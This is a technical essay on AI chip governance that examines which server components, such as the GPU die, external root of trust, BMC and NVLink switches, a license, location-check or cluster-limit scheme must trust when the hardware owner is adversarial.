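# Which server components a chip governance scheme must trust

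## The parts of an AI server and what it means to trust one

Chip governance means using features of AI hardware to show or enforce where AI chips are, who may run them, what they compute and how many of them work together. These chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, and the best-known kind is NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Interest in chip governance comes from export controls and from proposals for international agreements on large training runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for starting with hardware, that chips are physical objects from a supply chain with very few firms, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms.

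An accelerator shares a circuit board with many other chips. A good number of them run their own firmware, the low-level software a chip loads when it starts, and the party the regulator wants to constrain owns the whole board. The designer of a governance scheme has to decide which of these parts to trust and which to treat as if the owner had already compromised them.

### From the die outwards

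The accelerator die is the piece of silicon that does the computation. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside it in the same package and hold the model and its data unencrypted while the GPU works on them. In eight-GPU servers of NVIDIA's B300 generation, each GPU has 288 GB of this memory, according to Supermicro's sales brochure *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions*.

The die also contains small processors for control and security. NVIDIA has published little about them, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs their roles in the H100, an older GPU, by intercepting the exchanges between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing the results with patents. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that follows. The GPU System Processor (GSP) handles initialisation and resource management, and it negotiates encryption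 keys with the driver on the host computer. A processor called SEC2 decrypts and verifies incoming data. The factory burns a unique secret key into fuses on the die, and the chip uses that key to prove its identity.

Public accounts differ on which processor produces the proof. The patents point to SEC2, but it is the FSP according to a talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference, and the GSP does the signing according to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* Gu and colleagues think the choice between SEC2 and the FSP makes no difference to security, since both are inside the trusted boundary. That seems right for a scheme that trusts the whole die.

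A second security chip, the external root of trust (eRoT), sits on the board outside the GPU. According to the same forum answer, it controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware, starts before the FSP, and checks the FSP's firmware first. The FSP then checks that firmware again, using code fixed in the silicon. The person answering considered the eRoT more fundamental because it starts first. For governance, the FSP's check matters more, because an owner can replace a chip on a board far more easily than code inside a die. If the FSP's check is sound, a corrupted eRoT can do little except withhold firmware, offer firmware that the FSP will reject, or offer an old version with a genuine signature and a known vulnerability. Only a version check on the die would stop that old version.

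Some settings are also stored outside the die. Gu and colleagues report that the setting for the H100's confidential-computing mode can be stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset.

### The rest of the board, and the rack

NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists firmware for the company's eight-GPU server in 21 rows, 15 for the motherboard tray and six for the GPU tray. Broadcom, Intel, Delta, Micron and SK hynix make some of the parts, so NVIDIA does not control everything on the list.

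The GB300 NVL72 spreads the same kinds of parts over a rack. NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a table of cluster configurations, lists 18 compute trays per rack, each with two of NVIDIA's Grace CPUs. The rack has 72 GPUs, so each tray holds four. Separate switch trays connect all 72 over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. The B300 has its NVLink switch chips in the same tray as its GPUs, but the rack's switch trays are separate computers, each with its own CPU, operating system and management controller. Every GPU-to-GPU message between compute trays passes through one of them. The table below compares the B300 guide with NVIDIA's (2026) release notes for the rack.

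| Part | What it does | DGX B300 firmware list | GB300 NVL72 firmware list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host CPU and its boot firmware | Runs the operating system and GPU driver, hands work to the GPUs | Yes | Yes, in compute and switch trays |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Small separate computer for power, resets, fans, remote access and updates | Yes | Yes, in compute and switch trays |
| GPU-board management controller (HMC) | Does similar work for the GPU board | Yes | Yes, in compute trays |
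| Programmable logic (CPLDs and FPGAs) | Orders power and reset signals, connects control lines | Four CPLDs, one FPGA | Yes, in compute and switch trays |
| PCIe switches | Split the CPU's general-purpose PCIe links among several devices | Two, from Broadcom | No row |
| Retimers | Regenerate fast signals that fade over distance | No row | No row |
| NVSwitch | Joins the GPUs' NVLink connections | Yes, on the GPU tray | Yes, in switch trays |
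| Network cards | Connect the server to other servers | ConnectX-8, BlueField-3, Intel | ConnectX-8, BlueField-3 |
| Power supplies | Convert the incoming supply for the machine | Delta | Delta or LiteON, in power shelves |
| Voltage regulators | Step the board's supply down to the low voltage a die needs | No row | No row |
| Clock chips | Supply the timing signal that the other chips follow | No row | No row |
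| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | Standard security chip that keeps keys and boot records for the host | Yes | No row |

A part with an empty cell may still be present and have firmware. The B300 has no row for retimers, yet NVIDIA mentions a retimer in its notes on B300 firmware, on the path to the ConnectX-8 network cards. For the earlier DGX B200, NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.1* release notes list retimers from Astera Labs on both the motherboard and the GPU tray, each with a different firmware version. Programmable logic is also hard to inventory. In its manual for the management controller of a switch tray, NVIDIA warns that every component except a CPLD will report a meaningful version number.

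The BMC has the widest reach of the parts outside the GPU. According to NVIDIA, for example, the one on its BlueField network card can switch the power on and off, reset the machine, read voltages and temperatures, control fans and give an administrator a remote console. A BMC stays on when the host is off and usually has its own network port. Researchers have found serious flaws in these controllers.

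### Trust, measurement and attestation

In security engineering, a trusted part is one that can break a claim by failing or by falling under an attacker's control. The trusted computing base is the set of all such parts, so it depends on the claim. For example, a network card that carries only encrypted traffic is in the trusted computing base for the claim "the data will arrive" but not for the claim "nobody read this data". Designers try to keep the set small because each extra part is another target for an attacker.

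A root of trust is the small hardware block, with its keys and first boot code, where all later checks start. Nothing checks the root itself, so chip designers put its first code in read-only memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how this works in NVIDIA's recent GPUs. The FSP starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power. The driver on the host then sends it the memory address of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the firmware changes), a public key and a signature. The FSP verifies the signature and starts that firmware, which then verifies and loads the software that runs the GPU System Processor (GSP). This process, in which each stage starts the next only if its signature is valid, is called secure boot.

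In measurement, a component computes a hash of the firmware or configuration that a part loaded and records it, whether or not the signature was good. Attestation sends that record to somebody else, signed with a key that identifies the hardware. The recipient compares the recorded hash with a reference value, which is the hash the vendor publishes for a given release. NVIDIA ships files of reference values with most of the firmware for the GB300 rack, though its release notes list none for the power shelves.

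Suppose an inspector wants to know which firmware an NVSwitch loaded. NVIDIA documents the following exchange for the switch tray of the previous rack, the GB200.

1. The inspector picks a random 256-bit number *n*, called a nonce, and sends it to the tray's BMC with the name of the component.
2. The BMC passes *n* to the external root of trust that guards the switch chip's firmware.
3. That chip returns the measurements *m*, which cover its own firmware and the switch's, with a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ *m*). Here *k* is a private key known only to that chip, and ‖ means that the two values go into the signature together.
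4. The inspector fetches the chip's certificates, confirms that they lead back to NVIDIA, checks *s* against the matching public key, and compares *m* with the reference value.

The BMC carries every message here but is not part of the trusted computing base for the result. It can block the request, but if it changes *m*, the signature no longer matches. The nonce stops it from replaying an old report made before somebody loaded different firmware. However, NVIDIA's command-line tool makes the nonce optional, and the BMC generates one if the user omits it. An inspector who omits the nonce must therefore trust the BMC to ensure that the report is current.

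GPUs attest in much the same way. A post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explains that the host's driver takes the place of the BMC and that the measurements cover the driver and the GPU's own boot firmware. In both cases, a good result means that hardware holding a certain key reported certain hashes. The firmware behind those hashes may still have bugs, and anyone who extracts the key can sign any hashes they like.

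### Four governance functions

Proposals for chip governance mostly use four functions: a location check, a license to operate, a claim about a workload and a limit on cluster size. Each depends on facts about the hardware and fails if any of those facts is false.

A location check shows roughly where an accelerator is. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes one version in which servers in known places ping the chip and the reply time sets an upper bound on its distance from them. This works if the key that signs the replies exists only in that chip, the servers are where the verifier believes them to be, and their timing is right. The rest of the owner's server barely matters, because a hostile board can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make a signal travel faster. A copied key breaks the check, since whoever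 holds the copy can answer from a permitted country on behalf of a chip that has left it.

A license to operate lets an accelerator run only while it holds valid permission. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a chip that uses up its license as it performs operations, then slows down or turns off. This function fails if anyone other than the issuer can produce a license, if the owner can get work past the circuit that checks for one, or if the owner can reset the count of work done. The count must survive a loss of power, but if the chip stores it in flash memory on the board, the owner can restore an earlier value.

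Claims about a workload are harder to prove. An owner may want to show how much computation a training run used, or which data went into it, without handing over code or model weights. The software that the chip measured must be the software that ran, the data that entered must be the data in the report, and no unreported chips can have contributed to the run. The first two conditions involve the host, because code and data reach the GPU through the host's CPU and memory. Attestation from one server can't establish the third, because an owner can attest truthfully about the accelerators in one building while a second building full of them goes uncounted.

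The fourth function limits how many accelerators can work as one cluster. In CNAS's version, called bandwidth bottlenecking, a chip may communicate at high speed with only a certain number of others. The die must therefore control every fast path that leaves it and identify the chip at the other end. NVLink is the obvious path, but the ConnectX-8 cards on the B300's GPU tray also provide a path out of the server. The permitted slow links must also be too slow for the training that the regulator wants to prevent. Researchers keep finding ways to train over slower links, so CNAS would let the exporter update the limits.

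### When the adversary owns the machine

Much of the hardware for these functions comes from confidential computing, a set of processor features that isolate a customer's workload from whoever operates the machine. Vendors sell it mainly to people who rent computers in the cloud. NVIDIA is selling its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with what it calls the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, meaning the isolation is supposed to cover the whole rack.

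Gu and colleagues already assume a strong attacker, who may control the host's boot firmware and operating system, tamper with traffic between CPU and GPU, reach the GPU through the BMC, reflash its firmware, or pull it out of its slot. Their threat model excludes denial of service, since an operator can always switch the machine off. It also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the connections or memory inside, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

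Excluding physical attacks and denial of service is harder to justify when the attacker owns the chips. A cloud operator who opens up a customer's GPU risks its business for one customer's data. An owner who wants to escape a license can work on its own chips for years, breaking several to learn a method that may then work on thousands more. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) notes that commercial versions of these security features are not generally built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. O'Gara and colleagues would require resistance even to state-level attackers. The designer also has to decide what the chip does when the owner blocks its messages. A license that expires unless renewed handles this case, but a blocked location check only produces no response.

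Another difference is who chooses the software that configures the GPU, and I think people who propose reusing confidential computing as it stands miss this difference most often. The GPU takes its configuration from a confidential virtual machine, an isolated software environment on the host CPU that holds the customer's code and data before they go to the GPU. Gu and colleagues include this virtual machine in the trusted computing base, which is reasonable for a cloud customer, who chose the software in it. Under governance, the supervised party chooses that software, so the scheme relies on the party it is supposed to constrain unless the verifier also checks what runs in the virtual machine.

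Owners differ in how much they mind being caught. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and the last two matter most for the choice of components. A covert owner wants to cheat while appearing to comply, perhaps to keep buying chips or stay inside a treaty, so the risk of leaving evidence is enough to deter it. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident hardware, on which interference leaves a lasting mark, could suffice where inspectors can visit occasionally. Even a chip that stops answering pings is a problem for such an owner, because it raises suspicion.

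An overt owner no longer cares about being detected. It may have smuggled the chips or left the agreement. Tamper evidence and location checks don't restrain it, and it has no reason to make claims about its workloads. Only a license or cluster limit that the hardware enforces still has any effect, and only while the hardware resists attack. The owner will also decline firmware updates, so a flaw that the vendor patches everywhere else stays open in its machines unless the license forces the update.

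### Two designs

A die-only design trusts the accelerator die and its root of trust and treats the rest of the server as hostile. The die verifies its own firmware, holds its own key, checks licenses and answers pings. Chips encrypt and authenticate the data they exchange across the board end to end, so a BMC, retimer or switch between them can delay or drop data but cannot read or forge it. The designer must also decide how to handle parts just outside the die: the stacked memory in the same package, the flash chip that stores the firmware, and any counter that must keep its value through a power cut.

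An all-component design requires attestation from every programmable part of the server. Each BMC, switch, network card and logic device gets an identity key and a way to measure its firmware, and a remote verifier compares all the measurements with reference values before accepting the server. NVIDIA already supports attestation in several network and switch chips, including the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The verifier needs a current reference value for every part and firmware release, and a rule for parts that cannot identify themselves, which may include retimers, voltage regulators and clock chips, depending on the model.

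## Trusting only the accelerator die: licenses and location checks

A design that trusts only the accelerator die still needs the board, because the die has no network connection of its own and gets its power, clock signal and firmware from other chips. The design therefore treats the board as a messenger. This works if the owner gains nothing by altering a message and loses something by stopping it. Licenses fit that description well, and so do location checks, with one important exception.

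### How a license reaches the die

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a protocol in which the chip stores no secret. The chip keeps an allowance, a count of the operations it may still perform, which starts at zero each time the chip powers on.

1. The die draws a random 128-bit number *r*, the nonce, and keeps a copy.
2. The host computer reads *r*, and the owner sends it to the authorizer, which might be a national regulator or a group of treaty states.
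3. If the authorizer approves, it signs the nonce together with an allowance *a*. The license is *s* = Sign(*k*, *r* ‖ *a*), where *k* is the authorizer's private key.
4. The owner passes the license back to the die, which checks it against a public key built into its circuits and against the *r* it kept.
5. If both match, the die adds *a* to its allowance, discards *r* and draws a new nonce.
6. Each operation takes one off the allowance. At zero, the chip stops work until another license arrives.

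Steps 2 and 4 can use any channel. For a data center that has lost its network connection, Petrie suggests satellite links or even carrying the files on a storage device.

Even an owner who controls every other chip in the server can't alter a license, because changing *r* or raising *a* invalidates the signature, and making a new one requires *k*, which never leaves the authorizer. An old license fails because the die has since moved on to another nonce. A license meant for the neighboring chip fails because that chip generated a different nonce. If the board delays a license, it only holds up the owner's own work.

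The owner can still cut the chip off from the authorizer, but then the allowance runs down and the chip stops. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch. He chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection. However, the authorizer can't take a license back, so an owner who leaves an agreement keeps whatever allowance is already on the die. Smaller allowances therefore give tighter control, but Petrie would still let a license last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop honest users.

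A license's allowance falls with work done, not with time, so an owner could load several licenses into an idle chip and save them for as long as the chip stays powered. The authorizer therefore has to ration licenses per chip, which requires knowing which chip generated each nonce. A nonce is a random number that doesn't identify the chip, so an owner with 1,000 approved chips and 1,000 smuggled ones could submit nonces from either group. The total amount of work would stay capped, but the authorizer wouldn't know which chips were doing it. A simple fix is for the authorizer to add a device number to the message it signs and for the die to compare that number with its own.

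### The 2024 firmware design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), an earlier proposal, uses device numbers in a license check that a vendor could send out as a firmware update, even to chips it had already sold. Its example license allows one chip 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about six days at 2 GHz. Cycles are a good unit when the board can't be trusted, because an owner who slows the clock also slows the computation.

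In its basic form, this version has no nonce. At startup the chip looks for a license in its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. It accepts the license if the device number matches its own, the license number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is sensible, and the signature matches a regulator's public key stored in the firmware. The chip then records the license number and starts work. Any unused allowance is lost when the power goes off.

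An owner can restore an old copy of anything the chip keeps in flash memory on the board, so the record of used licenses is the weak point. Having the chip sign the record doesn't help, because the old record also has a genuine signature. Petrie proposes recording used licenses in eFuses, which are fuses on the die that the chip can blow but never restore. He guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. At one bit per license, 100 bits over a five-year life would mean licenses of about 18 days each. For chips with no secure memory at all, he suggests that the chip make a random request at each startup for the regulator to sign, which is essentially the nonce protocol of 2025.

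A firmware license also depends on rollback protection, the version check that keeps an owner from reinstalling an earlier release that lacks the license code. The usual method is a minimum version number that can only go up. Petrie would want the chip to attest to that number, so a regulator can confirm that the owner installed the update.

He thought a proof of concept might take three months, a sturdier version six, and deployment a year in the best case. He offered it as a stopgap while vendors built something better into the hardware. He accepted that physical attacks could defeat it, but he hoped they would be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

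### Thousands of switches on one die

When firmware enforces the rules, an attacker has only one check to defeat. The 2025 design puts thousands of small security blocks across the die. Each block runs the whole protocol with its own nonce and allowance, and controls a piece of logic that the chip needs. Without an allowance, that logic stops working. Petrie's example is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left or right.

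The blocks are small. Checking the signature takes most of the space, and Petrie cites a published circuit that does it in under 9,000 logic gates. A random number generator can take as few as 70 transistors. At four transistors per gate, he estimates that a whole block needs under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use under 400 million, which is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

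Having many blocks helps against the attacker Petrie wants to stop, a secret project with about a billion dollars trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more. He treats a nation-state working openly as the harder, more ambitious case. The attacker has to get past block after block, by voltage glitching or by editing the circuit, without damaging the useful logic beside each one, whereas in most computer security the attacker has to succeed only once.

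I think this argument depends heavily on where the blocks sit. If each one controls a single compute unit, unlocking half of them gives the owner half the chip's compute units, which may be worth having. If they sit on paths that every calculation uses, a few locked blocks are enough to spoil the result. Petrie asks for an audit of the chip's layout to confirm that every computing and data path passes through several blocks.

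The random source also needs attention. An owner who could push a block into repeating an old nonce could use an old license again. Petrie would combine several sources of randomness so that biasing one of them isn't enough. Accidental repeats are not a worry. He puts the chance of a nonce matching an earlier licensed one at about 10⁻²⁵, given 36 trillion past licenses. (His stated inputs, with 1,000 blocks per chip, actually multiply out to 3.6 trillion, so the chance is even smaller.)

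Some blocks could work differently so that they don't all share the same weakness. One variant replaces the random number with a block number and a counter in fuses. Another uses shared secret keys, in case quantum computers break today's public-key signatures. A third uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, the authorizer holds a copy, and each nonce picks 50 positions whose bits make up the license. After about 100 monthly licenses, an owner may know half of the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the unknown bits in a new license would then take 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one per second.

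That estimate seems to overstate the difficulty of the attack. It holds for a typical nonce, which requires 25 unknown bits, but an owner who can reset the block to get fresh nonces will get some that require mostly known bits. Averaged over nonces, a guess succeeds with probability (3/4)⁵⁰, about one in 1.8 million, so breaking one block takes roughly three weeks.

Petrie acknowledges the design's drawbacks. He puts the nonce output at about 10 kB per chip, which fits roughly 1,000 blocks, since 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes would come to 160 kB. A network could easily carry either amount, but the operator of a data center with no outside connection would have to let out random-looking data, which can hide other information. A faulty block could lock out a legitimate user, and placing thousands of blocks complicates the chip's physical design. Outsiders would need to inspect the design, manufacturing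 and key handling before they trusted the scheme. Anyone who stole the private keys could license any chip, and if every copy of the keys were lost, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together.

The biggest limit is time. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work.

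### Measuring distance with a ping

In a location check, the verifier does the timing. A landmark, which is a server in a known place, sends a nonce to the chip and starts a timer. The host passes the nonce to the GPU, the GPU signs it with its identity key, and the host sends the signature back. The host has to take part because a GPU can't run an internet protocol by itself. The undated proposal *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends that the host only relay messages signed by the accelerator and be unable to produce them.

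If the round trip takes *t* and the signal's speed is *v*, the distance *d* to the signer satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber and 300 km in a vacuum. If a reply arrives after 8 ms, the signal had at most 4 ms each way, so the chip is within 800 km if the signal went through fiber and within 1,200 km whatever route it took.

Suppose the owner tells the board to hold every reply for 5 ms. The landmark then measures 13 ms, and the bounds grow to 1,300 km and 1,950 km. The chip is still inside the larger circle, so the delay only weakens the evidence. A GPU that signs slowly has the same effect.

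A slow reply therefore doesn't show where the chip is, so a scheme has to require the owner to show that it is in an allowed place. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests a time limit after which the verifier must assume that the chip could be in a restricted place. For a landmark 1,000 km from the nearest restricted border, the limit would be 10 ms at the speed of light in fiber, or 6.7 ms at its speed in a vacuum. The owner can still refuse to answer, so missing the limit has to have a consequence. For example, an authorizer could refuse to sign the next license until the chip replies in time.

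No signal can beat the vacuum limit, but honest chips often fail to meet it. Based on its experiments with real ping times, IAPS guessed that chips close to a landmark might miss it more than half the time. Internet traffic rarely takes a direct route. In IAPS's data, a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

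One way around this is to calibrate. Landmarks ping each other to measure the normal delays in a region, then use those to convert a chip's delay into an estimated distance. This gives tighter estimates, but the chip's owner can manipulate them. A private line over dark fiber (unused cable that anyone can lease) avoids congestion and detours, so its delays are shorter than normal and the chip looks closer than it is. Delaying replies to some landmarks and not others can also shift the estimate. IAPS cites research in which this kind of delay moved an apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Neither method can beat the hard limit for fiber, because light travels no faster in a private cable than in a public one. Only a radio or satellite link could.

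Location checks require trusted landmarks. According to IAPS, an attacker who controls a third of them can shift the estimate by about 700 km. A die-only design can treat the owner's whole server as hostile, but it still relies on the verifier's equipment.

### When the key is somewhere else

The checks described so far locate whatever holds the signing key. If the key is in one country and the computing happens in another, the check correctly locates the key but not the computing.

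*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes an owner who ships the real GPU abroad and leaves a decoy in place to answer the pings. This could happen if somebody extracts the GPU's key.

It could also happen without an attack on the die, if the key is on another chip. IAPS and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) both suggest that a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) could hold the key. In a server like the B300, the TPM is part of the host, so an owner could leave the host and its TPM running in a permitted country and move the GPUs elsewhere. The key therefore has to be on the accelerator die, and the die should sign only for itself. The owner couldn't then pass the check by forwarding the ping to a GPU abroad, because forwarding takes time.

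Tee and Happel propose identifying chips without the key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model, and a program can reveal them by having the GPU's compute units race to increment a shared counter. The order in which they succeed serves as a fingerprint. Before sale, the verifier records each chip's fingerprints for many random seeds, and later has the chip run a seed not used in an earlier check. On 24 rented H200s, one run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs matched it every time.

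The method is hard to use for location checks because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a location check measures replies in milliseconds. If an owner found a way to run the program 1% faster, for instance by overclocking, the 29 ms saved would hide a move of up to 2,900 km at fiber speed. Tee and Happel acknowledge this problem in general terms and add that the method needs tests on many more chips and across different temperatures and ages. For now, it is promising for recognizing a chip but weak for locating one.

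### Prototypes and measured accuracy

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary ping check has worked on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA is building its own version while Congress considers a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. In December 2025, The Decoder, citing Reuters, described NVIDIA's version as optional software that uses the GPU's confidential-computing features and the communication delay to NVIDIA's servers to work out which country a chip is in. TechInformed added that the software would come first to Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation, and that NVIDIA was exploring options for older chips.

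NVIDIA has since released a fleet-monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, whose agent runs on the host. The GPU signs evidence about its firmware, and NVIDIA's servers check it daily or on demand. These checks work on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The announcement describes inventory, health and integrity checks but does not mention locating chips by measuring delay. The service is voluntary, and a smuggler would have no reason to install it.

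The best published measurements I know of come from outside NVIDIA. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports tests on rented GPUs, using public servers and measurement probes as landmarks. The results depended heavily on how close the nearest landmark was.

| Test | Landmarks that replied | Result | False locations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
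| Earlier run, machine in Sofia | 30 | Smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |
| Server with an older V100 GPU | 167 | Within 270 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |
| Server with a B200 GPU | 169 | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |

In the B200 test, the nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 ms, which puts the machine within 79 km at fiber speed. That is close to the precision needed at a difficult border. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which are about 100 km apart. A 0.79 ms reply to a landmark in Gdansk would rule out Kaliningrad at fiber speed, but not at vacuum speed, which increases the radius to about 118 km.

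Unlike in a real governance check, the reply in this test came from the server's network software and carried no signature from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay combine the timing with a GPU fingerprint in one certificate and argue that this makes up for the missing signature. Their argument is reasonable for a customer running code on the rented machine. It is much weaker when the owner controls the machine, because nothing in the timed exchange shows that the GPU is in the server that answered. One probe also had to be discarded because its registered location was wrong, which made its reply time physically impossible.

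Even a perfect check covers only chips that are switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage, before anyone installs the chip.

### What the die has to hold

A location check needs only two things from the die, an identity key and firmware that signs only for that chip. A license needs more, including some parts that are outside the die or don't exist in current products.

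| What the design needs | What it is for | Where it is today |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Signing location replies and attestation reports | On the die, in fuses, in the H100 |
| Authorizer's public key | Checking licenses | Proposed: in firmware (2024) or fixed in the circuits (2025) |
| Random source | Nonces that the owner can't predict or repeat | Probably on the die, since the H100 already negotiates encryption keys |
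| Allowance counter | Limiting work between licenses | Proposed; can be ordinary memory that resets to zero |
| One-way memory | Recording used licenses in designs without a random nonce | Fuses on the die, with unknown spare room |
| Rollback protection | Refusing old firmware that has no license check or a known flaw | At least partly on a separate chip in the H100 |
| Gate on essential logic | Making an expired license stop the chip | Proposed |

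Rollback protection worries me most. According to NVIDIA's product brief for one H100 model, which Petrie quotes, a "CEC device" provides it by checking the GPU's firmware memory before the GPU can start. Petrie read this as evidence that the H100 already had what firmware licensing needs, although he also called the public documentation quite limited. But the device seems to be the external root of trust on the board, in which case a die-only design would lack rollback protection unless the die also enforces a minimum firmware version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that the H100's protection is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be needed.

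Even fuses on the die can depend on the board. Blowing a fuse takes a higher voltage than normal operation, and Petrie warns that an owner might disable the supply. If the chip granted the allowance first and blew the fuse to record the license afterwards, the owner could cut that voltage and reuse the license. The chip should therefore blow the fuse, read it back, and only then add to the allowance.

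Some accelerators have two dies. The B200 joins two in one package, and Alpay and Alpay could tell them apart by timing alone, with 74 compute units on each. If only one die had the gate and the other could work alone, half of the accelerator would run without a license. Each die needs its own gate, or the designer has to trust the connection between the dies.

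## Encrypting the traffic between chips

A license or a ping reply is a short message that needs only a signature, but workload claims and cluster limits depend on much larger flows of data. An H100 can exchange 900 GB per second with other GPUs over NVLink, through switches and wiring that the owner controls. Public-key signatures are far too slow for that, so two chips use public-key cryptography once to agree on a secret key, then use that key with a fast cipher to protect the data. The switches and wiring carry only ciphertext.

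### Agreeing on a key across a hostile board

NVIDIA's GPUs and the host's driver agree on keys through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, according to the company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). In the textbook version, with signatures on both sides, chips A and B start from two public numbers, *g* and *p*.

1. A picks a secret random number *a* and sends *g*ᵃ mod *p*. B picks *b* and sends *g*ᵇ mod *p*.
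2. Each chip signs both values with its identity key and attaches its certificate.
3. Each chip checks the other's certificate and signature.
4. A raises B's value to the power *a*, and B raises A's value to the power *b*. Both get *g*ᵃᵇ mod *p*, which they hash into a session key *K*.

A switch that relays these messages can read *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ, but there is no known practical way to compute *g*ᵃᵇ from them with today's computers. Because the messages are signed, the switch would need an identity key from a genuine die to run one exchange with A and another with B and read everything that passed between them. NVIDIA runs its exchange inside SPDM, a standard protocol that board components use to identify themselves.

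The cipher is AES-GCM, which encrypts a message and also produces a tag that proves nobody altered it. For each message the sender picks an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit number that it must never use twice with the same key. It splits the message into blocks *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, and computes

*C*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ⊕ AES(*K*, IV ‖ *i* + 1)

*T* = GHASH(*H*, *D*, *C*) ⊕ AES(*K*, IV ‖ 1), where *H* = AES(*K*, 0)

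Here ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, *C* is the ciphertext and *T* is the tag. GHASH is a fast checksum that depends on the secret value *H*. *D* is data that the tag covers but the cipher leaves readable, such as the address a switch needs for routing. The receiver recomputes *T* and discards the message if the result differs. Petrie and Aarne note that a chip can compute the AES part before the data arrives, so the encryption itself adds almost no delay.

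If a sender repeats an IV under the same key, the AES parts cancel and *C* ⊕ *C*′ = *P* ⊕ *P*′. An eavesdropper learns how the two messages differ, and can also work out *H* and forge tags. Forgery is usually the bigger problem in chip governance, because most of the data belongs to the owner anyway. The owner also controls the power and reset lines and could try to rewind the counter that produces the IVs, so the chip should make new keys at every reset. NVIDIA's GPUs destroy their session keys when they reset, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

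The sender and receiver each count the messages, and the receiver decrypts with its own IV. A replayed message fails because the receiver has moved on to the next number. If a switch drops a message, the next one fails too, so the receiver detects the loss. However, it can't distinguish a sender that has stopped from a switch that has dropped the last few messages.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

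Petrie and Aarne extend this to a whole training cluster. In their design, each accelerator has a "guarantee processor" that checks that the accelerator is used according to agreed rules. In a die-only design, a security processor on the die would do this job. Petrie and Aarne's protocol has seven steps.

1. The developer declares a graph that lists, by device ID, which chips will send data to which others.
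2. The processor at each chip reads the graph and lists the chips it has to send to.
3. It gets those chips' public keys. In one version it asks an outside governance system, which returns the keys with an approval certificate and may set limits on bandwidth or time. In the other version it looks them up in a local table.
4. It generates a random AES-GCM key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
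5. It encrypts that key with the public key of each approved receiver and sends out the results.
6. Each receiver decrypts the keys sent to it, and can also check that it has approval to communicate with those senders.
7. It loads the approved keys into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

Each sender uses one key for all its receivers, because chips often send the same data to many others during AI training. If 72 GPUs all exchange data with one another, the cluster needs 72 keys, compared with 2,556 if every pair had its own. But each receiver then holds the sender's key, so an attacker who breaks into one chip can read everything its partners send and forge messages from them to others. To limit the forgery, Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of what they have sent, using a private key that no receiver has.

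The protocol can limit cluster size because a chip without the key can't use the data. A governance system that hands out the public keys can refuse to approve a graph with too many chips. The local-table version needs a rule on the die. Each chip could send a hash of the full member list along with its key, accept only partners with the same hash, and reject any list above the limit. Capping each chip's number of partners would not be enough, because an owner could connect 10,000 chips in a ring with two partners each, and a common method for adding up gradients (the updates to a model that each chip computes) needs only a ring.

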